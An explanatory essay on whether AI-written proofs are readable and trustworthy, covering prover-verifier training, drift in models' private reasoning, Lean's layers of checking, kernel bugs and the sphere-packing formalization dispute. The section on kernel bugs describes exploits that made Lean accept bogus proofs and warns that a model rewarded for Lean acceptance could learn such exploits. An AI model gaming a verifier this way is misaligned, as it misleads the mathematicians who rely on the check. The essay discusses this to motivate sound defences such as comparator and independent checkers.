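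Kim and Lee tried this with a much weaker model, Llama-2-7b. Their solver got 57.0% of a set of school arithmetic problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after a second model rewrote the solutions. A prover trained by something close to the original game got only 22.3% right. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because this prover could not reason before writing, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could also have lowered its accuracy. The rewritten solutions looked shorter and better organized, but no human readers tested them.

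This method is harder to apply to theorems. Kim and Lee count a rewritten solution as faithful if it has the same final answer as the original. Every attempted proof of a theorem ends with the same statement, so a rewrite that broke the argument would still pass this test. The original game has a similar problem, because it requires knowing which solutions are right. For proofs, this requires expert grades or a trusted grader. A Lean proof of the same theorem would not be enough, because a written proof of a true theorem can still be wrong.

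### The 2025 Olympiad proofs

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but their proofs read very differently. The roundup *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) collects reactions. The Olympiad's president said that graders found Google's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. Ernest Davis, who once came sixth in the US Mathematical Olympiad, compared OpenAI's to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker who "regularly mutters reassurances". Another reader found one of OpenAI's proofs impenetrable and Google's proof of the same problem hard but readable. Alexander Wei of OpenAI apologized in advance for the "distinct style" of what he called a very experimental model.

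Experts could still check OpenAI's proofs. Three former Olympiad medallists graded them and agreed on the scores, although some proofs were five to ten pages long, as Wei told Scientific American in *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Google's model got the same score with clearer proofs, so the odd style was evidently not necessary for that level of accuracy.

Some readers blamed heavy reinforcement learning, and others thought the proofs looked like private working that had been left in the submission. Either explanation could be right. Google says it gave its model a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints, which may have helped its style. But Marcus pointed out in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that neither company gave much detail about how its system worked.

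### When private working drifts from English

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects further examples of strange language in models' private working. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025, switched between English and Chinese, and penalizing this made its working more readable but its answers worse. The evaluation organisation METR found the lines "Ear illusions" and "But forging above" in GPT-5's working. In another study cited in the paper, removing the unintelligible parts of models' working considerably reduced performance, so text that means nothing to a person can still help a model reach its answer.

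A model can write a clean proof after messy working, so none of this shows that the submitted proofs are hard to read. But Sullivan and Koller mention that users also complain about odd phrasing in finished text. In one example, a Claude model wrote "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge.

They attribute the drift to training on final answers, which does not directly constrain how the model writes its working. They prove that a model's language can then move arbitrarily far from human language while its reward keeps rising, but that training a model to imitate a fixed body of text limits how far it can move. In their experiments, drift appeared when the model had to learn tasks it could not already do. Separate training runs from the same model and data produced different language, so even a similar model may have trouble reading the result.

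A stronger claim in the paper is that limiting drift necessarily limits accuracy. This is true under their definition, but the definition covers more than language. They measure drift as

LD(π) = E[D_KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))],

the average divergence between what people would write in response to a problem x (P) and what the model π writes, including the final answer. Suppose people get a problem wrong 10% of the time, and a model writes perfectly ordinary English but gets it wrong with probability ε. The wrong answers contribute 0.1 · ln(0.1/ε) to the drift, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. A model that wrote flawless English and never made a mistake would therefore have infinite drift.

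Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that reasoned as people do would have to attach right answers to wrong arguments, which would change what the arguments mean. But a model could also write, in plain English, the correct argument that few people find. So the theorem does not show that readable working has to make a model less accurate.

### Can a weaker model use the working?

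Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether a strong model's reasoning helps a weaker model solve the same problem. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law-school admissions tests. They cut off each correct trace at many points and asked two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, to finish the problem using the part before the cut.

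Their main measure, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all the cuts. For example, if the small models solved 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of problems after reading one, two, three and four quarters of the working, the average would be 60%. A model that states the answer in its first line could score well, so they also measure how evenly the help is spread.

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer rank | Brevity rank |
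|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

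Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and conclude that there is a trade-off between the two. The table gives weaker support for this, since the correlation between the ranks of the 12 models is only about −0.17, and it is close to zero without GPT-OSS-120B. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are near the top on both measures. The narrow margin of error they give, −0.42 to −0.36, suggests that they counted many observations per model, so it is a poor guide to how another model would do.

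Transfer correlates more strongly with length (0.68) than with accuracy. Longer working tends to help the small models, perhaps because it skips fewer steps.

Transfer utility also helped predict whether a small model could check the working. On the mathematics problems, Phi-3-Mini's warnings were more often right when the working came from a model with high transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.90 for errors the researchers had inserted and 0.87 for natural ones. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, probably because the small models did not know enough science. Three open models that developers can use to score answers in training gave correct working about the same score whether its transfer utility was high or low, so training on their scores would do little to increase transfer utility.

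### From small models to people

The arithmetic experiment is the best evidence that people can check what a small model can check. However, the verifier had to be the right size. Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, the prover produced long strings of empty phrases about introducing "useful notations". When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues say that poor settings could explain both failures. Nobody has established whether any verifier size would work for research proofs, or which.

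Models can also easily read some text that people cannot. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 study that compressed text until people could not read it, though models still read it almost as well as before. Repetition may also hinder a small model less than it hinders a person. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the highest transfer utility but the second most repetitive working. In the arithmetic experiment, a helpful solution from the fifth round begins by "calculating the age of Aliya", which is already given in the problem. Such a solution is easy to check, but an expert would find a long proof in that style exhausting.

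The contractors also judged only whether solutions were right. They did not have to explain the plan or use the idea on another problem. Kirchner and colleagues accept that their definition of checkability may not capture everything people want from legibility. Rewarding checkability could plausibly make a model spell out its steps, but there is little reason to expect it to make a proof explanatory.

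### Rewriting proofs for readers

Work on exposition is at an earlier stage. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) calls it a "fuzzier" training target than correctness, but predicts that models will improve at it considerably. Model-written texts often fail to relate a result to earlier work or to give an overview that helps readers decide whether to continue. The paper also warns that developers could over-optimize exposition, because some apparent mistakes in human exposition help the reader.

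One proposal is to make machine-checkable language more readable. *Visored* (2026) describes a program that checks proofs in a restricted form of mathematical English, so a mathematician can read the same text that the program checks. Each step passes or fails separately, so a developer could reward a model for each correct step as well as for a finished proof, though this would still reward only correctness.

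Other systems find the proof first and rewrite it afterwards. *Danus* (2026) describes a system that builds a network of facts that have each passed a verifier. A list of the hundreds of facts behind a theorem would be faithful but unreadable, so the system writes a paper that adds motivation, improves the order and leaves out some routine details. The rewriting introduces errors much more often than the search does, typically where it compresses several facts into one. The developers therefore run the verifier again on the finished paper, which removes most of these errors.

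Since readers need different amounts of detail, *Mathematical Koans and Cartan Convexity* (2026) proposes keeping a short, exact core of each result and having a model write a version for each reader. A version might add background or leave out what the reader already knows, but every claim in it should be traceable to the core.

Some mathematicians still rewrite models' proofs themselves. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) reports that models supplied important ideas and proofs, but that the proofs had gaps and were overly technical. The researchers wrote the published versions to bring out the intuition and the geometry.

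Some direct evidence from readers suggests that better presentation helps. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) describes an interface that links a written proof to model-generated Lean code, so that readers can explore the argument through examples. In a study with 16 participants, people who used it answered comprehension questions more correctly and in more detail than people who used a chatbot. The sample is small, but this is the only experiment here that tested whether people understood a proof.

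## What a Lean check establishes and what it leaves open

Mathematicians who do not want to read a model's prose can ask for a Lean version instead. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who helps maintain Mathlib, did this on 11 July 2026, when a correspondent sent him a 12-page PDF. It described a counterexample that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had found to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. Buzzard replied that he was not reading AI-generated informal mathematics, and asked for the whole argument in Lean. Four hours later, Anthropic's model Fable had written a Lean file of 1,076 lines.

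In any finite group of order n, repeating an element n times has no effect. For example, the rotations of a square by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of order 4, and doing any one of them four times brings the square back to where it started. Grothendieck asked whether this also holds for finite group schemes, which generalize finite groups and which mathematicians can describe with rings called Hopf algebras. The counterexample is a group scheme of order 4 for which this is false.

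In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Buzzard says that checking the Lean file took him under five minutes. He first skimmed it to make sure it contained only theorems, because Lean is a programming language and a Lean file can delete files on the computer that runs it. He then confirmed, without needing to understand why the counterexample works, that the code compiled, that the theorem stated that a counterexample exists, and that its statement used only concepts from Mathlib.

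He had good reason to be wary of the PDF. Earlier that month he had asked two models to write an exposition of the theory of these group schemes. When he read it, he missed a false claim, to which a team with a formalization tool then found a counterexample. Fortune (2026) reports his view that language models tend to fill gaps with plausible filler because, unlike a human colleague, they don't risk their reputation by being wrong.

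Five minutes is unusually fast, and it helped that Buzzard is an expert in both Lean and the subject. In November he published four questions that anyone should ask before relying on a claim that Lean has checked a proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es…* (2026), an article on a Spanish technology site, lists them:

- Is the formal statement the right one?
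- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

### Misstated theorems

Even a very short formal statement can be wrong. Buzzard gives an example on Xena that, slightly rearranged, reads:

```lean
import Mathlib

def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The last two lines define a statement without proving it. The statement resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. But the Lean version uses the natural numbers, ℕ, which include 0 in Lean. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. The code still compiles because Lean accepts the definition of a false statement, though it would reject any attempted proof of it.

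A false statement does limited damage, since nobody can prove it. Mistakes that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous. Suppose an author tries to exclude 0 but types `a < 0` instead of `a > 0`. Lean will accept this:

```lean
theorem too_easy (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 3) (ha : a < 0) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n :=
  absurd ha (Nat.not_lt_zero a)
```

The proof uses the fact that no natural number is less than 0, so the hypothesis `ha` can never hold. The proof is valid, but the statement it proves applies to no numbers. Someone who saw only the last part of the statement and knew that Lean had accepted the proof might think that Fermat's Last Theorem has a one-line proof.

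The formal statement can also be sensible but differ from the paper's headline result, as it does in about 38 of the papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October.

### Definitions that Mathlib lacks

Buzzard thinks that a Lean expert can usually tell whether a statement is right. This is much harder if the statement uses concepts that Mathlib does not yet define, because the expert also has to read the new definitions and any definitions they depend on.

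The Hodge conjecture, an open problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations, is an extreme case. Somebody has proposed a formal statement of it for Google DeepMind's collection of formalized conjectures. At the time of Buzzard's post, this statement needed over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to express the conjecture, because Mathlib lacks several of the necessary concepts. One is the cycle class map, which relates smaller shapes inside a space to the topology of that space.

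The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists these groups as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Axiom's formal statement is in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code, in a file that imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 other files. A reader can skip most of those lines, but about 5,600 are crucial because they contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

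He says that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This is less circular than it sounds. If the code misdefined the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. So a proof is good evidence that no group is missing.

However, it is weak evidence against definitions that are too loose. If every finite simple group satisfied the definition of one entry on the list, the theorem would be true but trivial. To rule this out, someone has to read the definitions or test them, for example by proving that the group the code defines as the Monster has the right number of elements.

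### Compiling 13 million lines

Buzzard could compile the Hopf algebra file on his laptop, but Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is much larger. It contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, according to Anthropic's technical report. The code has 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform that Claude used, says the full code is more than five times the size of Mathlib.

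Claude wrote them in 11 days. For comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took people about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

When Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, he told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it. In Anthropic's announcement, he confirms that the code proves Fermat's Last Theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

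One attraction of a formal proof is that readers can, in principle, run the check themselves instead of trusting the author. Few mathematicians have a computer powerful enough to check a proof of this size, so most have to trust someone who does. That still takes much less trust than believing an expert who says a long proof looks right, because anyone who compiles the same code should get the same result, whereas referees may notice different things.

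### Hidden assumptions

Code that compiles may still assume something it should have proved. The Lean manual describes four levels of checking, each of which protects against more than the one before:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Two blue ticks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of the theorem, given everything the file imports |
| `#print axioms` | Reveals any `sorry` or extra axiom, including those in imported files |
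| `lean4checker` | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches code that added a theorem without a check |
| comparator with a second checker | Compares the theorem with a trusted copy, isolates harmful code, and guards against bugs in one checker |

According to the manual, the blue ticks are enough for everyday work between people who trust each other. But it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same "malicious" category as code written to deceive its user. The stronger checks are therefore the sensible default for model-written proofs.

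Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the ticks are not enough. The security company produced a bogus proof that earned both ticks in Lean 4.33.1. It works as follows:

1. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. If a user requests one byte at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string.
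2. The compiled version of the same function gave back the entire original string.
3. The tactic `native_decide` lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code. The proof could therefore show that the piece was empty and also that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof".
4. Anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel worked correctly here. When a proof uses `native_decide`, Lean adds an axiom that the compiled result is correct, and in this case the axiom was false. `#print axioms` listed it after the three standard ones, so anyone who ran that command would have been warned. Lean's developers fixed the most urgent part of the problem about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

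An assumption can also be part of the theorem itself, where `#print axioms` will not list it. In May 2026 ChatGPT disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, using a deep theorem from number theory. Within a week the company Logical Intelligence had formalized the argument, but it had proved in Lean only that the deep theorem implies the counterexample. This was a real result, and Buzzard saw what the company had proved when he looked at it. But Lean would list the same axioms even if the deep theorem were false.

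A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to complete a formalization that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. It took three weeks and 1.2 million lines. Much of it went beyond what Buzzard had thought possible a year earlier. So proving one hypothesis can take an enormous amount of mathematics.

### Comparator

The code itself can also mislead a reader about what a theorem says. A Lean file can introduce its own notation, so a symbol that looks like ordinary addition might mean something else. Comparator, a tool that the non-profit Lean FRO launched in June 2026, deals with this by taking the statement out of the prover's hands. The user writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem it could be:

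```lean
import Mathlib

theorem flt (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 3)
    (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := by
  sorry
```

The model or person who claims a proof supplies a second file, the solution, with the same theorem and no `sorry`. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes what happens next:

1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result. It then does the same with the solution.
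2. It checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition that the statement uses, are the same in both.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones.
4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through a second checker called nanoda.

If all this succeeds, the solution proves the theorem in the challenge file, however long or strange the code is. In a discussion among Lean users while the tool was in development, Rute (2025) explained that they needed it because nobody wants to check thousands of lines of AI-generated code by hand. The aim is for people to read only a small piece of Lean, the theorem statement and its definitions.

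The challenge file and everything it imports must still be trustworthy. The user also must not have compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, because malicious code could have changed the challenge without the user noticing.

Comparator also gives weaker guarantees when part of the challenge is to supply an answer. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. The solution has to define a statement called `ChallengeSolution` and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to it. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but Comparator would also accept a solution that defines `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial to prove. According to the documentation, someone must therefore always check the supplied definitions separately. A model might do this check, though in this example a person could do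 it at a glance.

### Bugs in the kernel

All these checks depend on the kernel, and in the summer of 2026 people found several ways to fool it. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and keep going, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have not settled it. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, but the disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

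Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, and reported it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), which Lean's creator, de Moura, published on 1 August, says that the developers proposed a fix one hour after the report and adopted it after a colleague reviewed it. They released the repaired version the same day.

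The kernel is supposed to check that every expression makes sense, for instance that a function on numbers receives a number. The bug affected an unusual kind of definition, in which a new type appears inside another type that has an unused input. The kernel skipped part of its check for such inputs, so an invalid expression could get through. The repair adds the missing check.

Comparator alone offered no protection, because the exported proof still contained the invalid expression and comparator passed it to the same faulty kernel. In this respect, the bug was worse than one Patrick Hulin had found a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit Hulin's bug, and comparator keeps such programs out.

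A second checker helps here if someone else wrote it. Nanoda is independent of the official kernel and is written in a different language, Rust. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes the general point that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Nanoda did not share the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", so it could have caught a proof that relied only on that bug.

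But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that Nanoda had a separate bug, and that Kumar showed one proof could exploit both. Independent checkers therefore protect very well against accidents, since an honest mistake would have to hit a flaw in each of them at once. They protect less well against someone who is looking for flaws, although every additional checker makes that person's job harder. Lean's developers promised to invest in more checkers, and the Lean Kernel Arena, which opened in April 2026, already compares several.

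This matters for model-written proofs because models are evidently good at finding such flaws. Hulin and Kumar had a model's help, and so did Trail of Bits. A model that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof could stumble on an exploit during training, and training would then reinforce it, just as it reinforces tricks that fool a grader. Using comparator with a second checker during training would make this less likely.

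Bugs in a checker are easier to recover from than mistakes by referees, though. Once a bug is fixed, anyone with the hardware can recheck old proofs without anyone rereading them, and those that depended on the bug will fail.

The checkers all rely on Lean's logic. If that logic were inconsistent, every correct checker would accept a contradiction, and reprogramming the checkers would not fix this. Hales is reassured by a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows that a logic of the kind Lean uses can be translated into ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. An inconsistency in that logic would therefore also be an inconsistency in this extended set theory, so Lean's foundations are about as safe as the ones mathematicians already rely on.

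### What people still have to read

A Lean check verifies the theorem, not the paper that came with it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks, both called autoformalization. The first is to produce any Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem, and the second is to translate a whole text faithfully, including its arguments. A model can succeed at the first task by replacing a faulty step with a different argument, which leaves the mistake in the paper.

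Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can faithfully translate every possible text. Faithful translation requires resolving a text's ambiguities, which they argue is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. But a mathematician can still check a particular translation, just as programmers can often tell that a particular program will stop. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true usually has to check just a few lines of translation.

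Learning to read those lines may not take long. Taylor attended a course on Lean in 2025 and thinks he was probably the worst student in it. He estimates that about ten hours of class time were enough for him to later check confidently that models had formalized his research papers correctly. This is one person's judgement of his own ability, and he was checking theorems he had proved himself. Someone comparing an unfamiliar theorem with its Lean version would also need to know the field.

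People still have to check the statement, including its hypotheses, and any definitions they cannot already trust. This took a few minutes for the Hopf algebra counterexample, but for the classification of finite simple groups it means checking thousands of lines that few people are qualified to judge. Each definition has to be checked only once. Buzzard could check the Hopf algebra statement quickly because other people had already reviewed Mathlib's definition of a Hopf algebra. If reviewers one day accept definitions of the sporadic groups into Mathlib, readers of later theorems will be able to rely on those too.

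## How readable machine-written Lean code is

Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can stop reading after its formal statement and definitions. Learning the argument, reusing part of it, or repairing the code after an update to Lean requires reading the proof itself, which is hard even when a person wrote it.

### Why Lean code is hard to read

The sentences of a written proof state what the author has established so far. Most lines of a Lean proof are instructions for changing the proof state (the list of known facts and remaining goals), and the code usually does not show the new state. In the earlier proof about even numbers, the line `rw [hs, ht]` changes the goal to (s + s) + (t + t) = (s + t) + (s + t), but that equation appears nowhere in the file. An editor that runs Lean displays it when the reader puts the cursor at the end of the line. Someone reading a printout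 has to work out the new state for this line and every later one.

Authors can make a proof easier to read by stating intermediate results with `have`. The line `have h : m + n = (s + s) + (t + t) := by rw [hs, ht]` shows the reader which equation the rewriting proves. Lean doesn't require such lines, though, and many proofs have few of them.

Automation hides steps too. The tactic `ring` hides little, because it only rearranges algebra. But `simp` simplifies a goal using a large collection of library theorems, and the code often doesn't show which ones it used. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) criticizes `euclid_finish`, a tactic from an earlier Lean version of Euclid's *Elements*, for hiding steps. One call can replace several of Euclid's sentences, and it may reach the conclusion by a different route from his.

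### Macbeth's case for a few large steps

The mathematician Heather Macbeth argues that automation can also make a proof easier to read. In *Proofs and the tools they use* (2025), she compares Lean proofs from recent AI papers with her own versions. Much of one AI proof was irrelevant, and the models generally did not seem to make full use of what `simp` and similar tactics can do by themselves. Her version of one proof, for a 1987 contest problem about integers, reduces to three steps: the equation implies that y² ≤ 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and one can check each case.

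Removing clutter is only part of what she wants. She recommends proofs with rather few steps, in which each step calls a standard algorithm with a precise scope. Her best example is a problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that if a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, then

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0.

Macbeth's solution is to write down another expression that clearly cannot be negative, expand it, and halve it. In Lean, this could look as follows:

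```lean
import Mathlib

example (a b c : ℝ) (h₁ : 0 < a + b - c)
    (h₂ : 0 < b + c - a) (h₃ : 0 < c + a - b) :
    0 ≤ a^2*b*(a - b) + b^2*c*(b - c) + c^2*a*(c - a) := by
  have h : 0 ≤ (b - c)^2*(b + c - a)*(c + a - b)
      + (c - a)^2*(c + a - b)*(a + b - c)
      + (a - b)^2*(a + b - c)*(b + c - a) := by positivity
  linarith
```

By hypothesis, any two sides of the triangle are together longer than the third. The tactic `positivity` confirms that the new expression is not negative, because each term is a product of a square and two positive numbers. `linarith` then multiplies everything out and shows that the expression is twice the one in the problem. A reader can skip both calculations and still see the whole idea, which is the choice of expression. Finding that expression is the difficult part, and Macbeth says that this style is hard for people to write but easy to read.

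Macbeth had not seen many AI-written proofs in this style. She suggests that some of the tactics may be too new, since `positivity` dates from 2022, and that models have few examples to learn from because people rarely write this way. Another tactic, `polyrith`, may not appear in the training data at all, because it replaces itself with its result. These explanations are guesses, and Macbeth's examples predate the models that wrote the research proofs of 2026. But she also points out that developers trained the systems only to produce proofs, not good ones. The same applies to any later model that is rewarded only for producing proofs Lean accepts.

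### The sphere-packing dispute

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that an arrangement called the E₈ lattice is the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions. She and four colleagues then solved the problem in 24 dimensions, and she received a Fields Medal in 2022. In early 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began to formalize the eight-dimensional proof in Lean. According to *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026), the team wanted a readable, maintainable and reusable version of the proof, along with a library for related work. They wrote a detailed plan of the argument, known as a blueprint, and opened the project to volunteers in June 2025.

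In a post for the Sphere Packing Project, the maintainers say they welcomed AI companies. In the autumn of 2025, the start-up Math, Inc. contributed proofs written by its model Gauss, including a version of a contour integral that the team had struggled with for months. The company then went quiet for over two months. On 30 January 2026, its chief executive told Hariharan that Gauss had finished the eight-dimensional proof.

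Gauss took five days on the first proof and expanded the code from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, which a later clean-up reduced to 60,000. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) says the team had expected the work to take another six months. Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks, using the original paper and other literature it looked up. The two proofs together came to about 200,000 lines. Hariharan's team checked that Gauss had not altered their definitions or added axioms, and a colleague ran the code through `lean4checker`.

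Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team did not dispute that the formalization was correct, but they had wanted to understand the proof better and to build something that others could use. They worried that if the company declared the project finished, nobody would have a reason to improve the code. Avigad's criticism depends on mathematicians already trusting the theorem. For a new theorem that only a model has proved, an ugly but valid Lean proof would show that the theorem is true.

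The team's specific complaints about the code are more useful for judging its readability:

- Some proofs run to hundreds of lines, which makes them hard to maintain.
- Other proofs establish trivial facts, such as 4 = 2 + 2, or special cases of theorems already in Mathlib.
- Gauss often repeated an argument where a person would have turned it into a lemma.
- It introduced many small definitions with hardly any lemmas about them.

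In Hariharan's thread *Discussion for Autoformalization* (2026), Chris Birkbeck, another member of the team, says he asked a model to list the new definitions and it found 161. Most were basic, such as a name for the set of complex numbers with positive real part. Kevin Buzzard replied that such definitions arguably make life worse, because the only way to prove anything about them is to replace them with what they stand for. They may help organize the code, but they also give the reader more names to look up. All the key definitions seem to have come from the human team.

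Even the people who wrote the blueprint could not easily tell which argument Gauss had used. When Hariharan and colleagues wrote their paper, they were still investigating how closely the code followed the intended proof. They found it interesting that the proof had been easier to generate than to clean up. Overall, the maintainers called the code extremely impressive for its scale, sophistication and quality, but not yet good enough to merge into their repository.

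Credit was another source of resentment. Hariharan told Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* that the team had spent two years on the project and had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of it. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. replied that the company had been too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time. He admitted that "in the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences", and promised to be more careful. The company also agreed to credit the team and to keep working with it on the code. Avigad reported that the community was cautiously optimistic, but Baez (2026), in *AI and formalization*, quotes Patrick Massot, another expert on formalization, as predicting that AI companies would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland" and advising young people to choose less shiny projects.

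### Formalizing with AI tools

A person who writes a formalization with AI help has more opportunity to keep it readable than one who receives 60,000 finished lines. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 mathematics students and researchers in late 2025 about how they wanted to work. Of the 27 who gave a usable answer, 19 wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, but 18 wanted to keep high-level control, and four never wanted to use AI. Five people complained about problems specific to formalization, such as models not writing code in their preferred style.

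Collins and colleagues also watched seven people with at least basic Lean experience translate written proofs into Lean. Each had six problems and could use any tools for three of them. Access to AI raised the chance of a correct formalization by 30 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 50 points. It had no clear effect on the time taken, but with only seven participants the study could easily have missed a large effect.

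Five of the seven participants wrote most of the code themselves and used AI to complete lines or find lemmas. One participant, who had limited experience, left most of the work to AI and solved only one problem. The study took place before coding agents became popular, so that approach would probably work much better with today's tools. Collins and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the finished code, so their results do not show whether human guidance made it clearer.

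### Whether shorter code is clearer

If machine-written proofs are too long, a second model can shorten them. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a small model to do this, using Lean to check that each shorter version was still valid. One of their methods was reinforcement learning with the reward

R = (|x| − |y|) / |x|,

where |x| is the length of the original proof and |y| that of the new one. They measure length in tokens, the individual names and symbols of the code. Shortening a proof from 100 tokens to 25 earns 0.75, and an invalid or longer proof earns nothing.

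The full system first removes tactics that do nothing. It then generates many shorter versions, keeps the shortest valid one, and repeats the process. It shortened proofs by an average of 87.9% on miniF2F, a collection of contest problems, and 57.2% on Putnam problems. The average length of the Putnam proofs fell by only 45%, from 1,468 tokens to 811, because long proofs, which most need shortening, shrank by a smaller percentage than short ones. ByteDance's Seed-Prover had written a 4,357-line proof of one problem from the 2025 Olympiad, with 16 times as many characters as a written proof of the same result, and few people would want to read it even at half that length.

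Gu and colleagues give evidence that shortening proofs helps computers. After shortening, more than a quarter of the proofs ran at least 1.5 times as fast, and a model trained on the shortened proofs did slightly better on miniF2F. They did not test whether people understood the shortened proofs better. Deleting pointless steps surely helps a reader, but the reward treats all valid deletions alike, as ProofRank's compressibility ratio does. If a powerful tactic could prove the triangle inequality above without the `have` line, the model would earn a reward for deleting the expression that contains the idea.

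Shortening code can also delete results that people want. An early version of the sphere-packing code included a general theorem about modular forms, the functions central to Viazovska's proof. The main result did not depend on the theorem, so it disappeared when Math, Inc. shortened the code. Birkbeck wanted it for Mathlib, and Poiroux restored it at his request.

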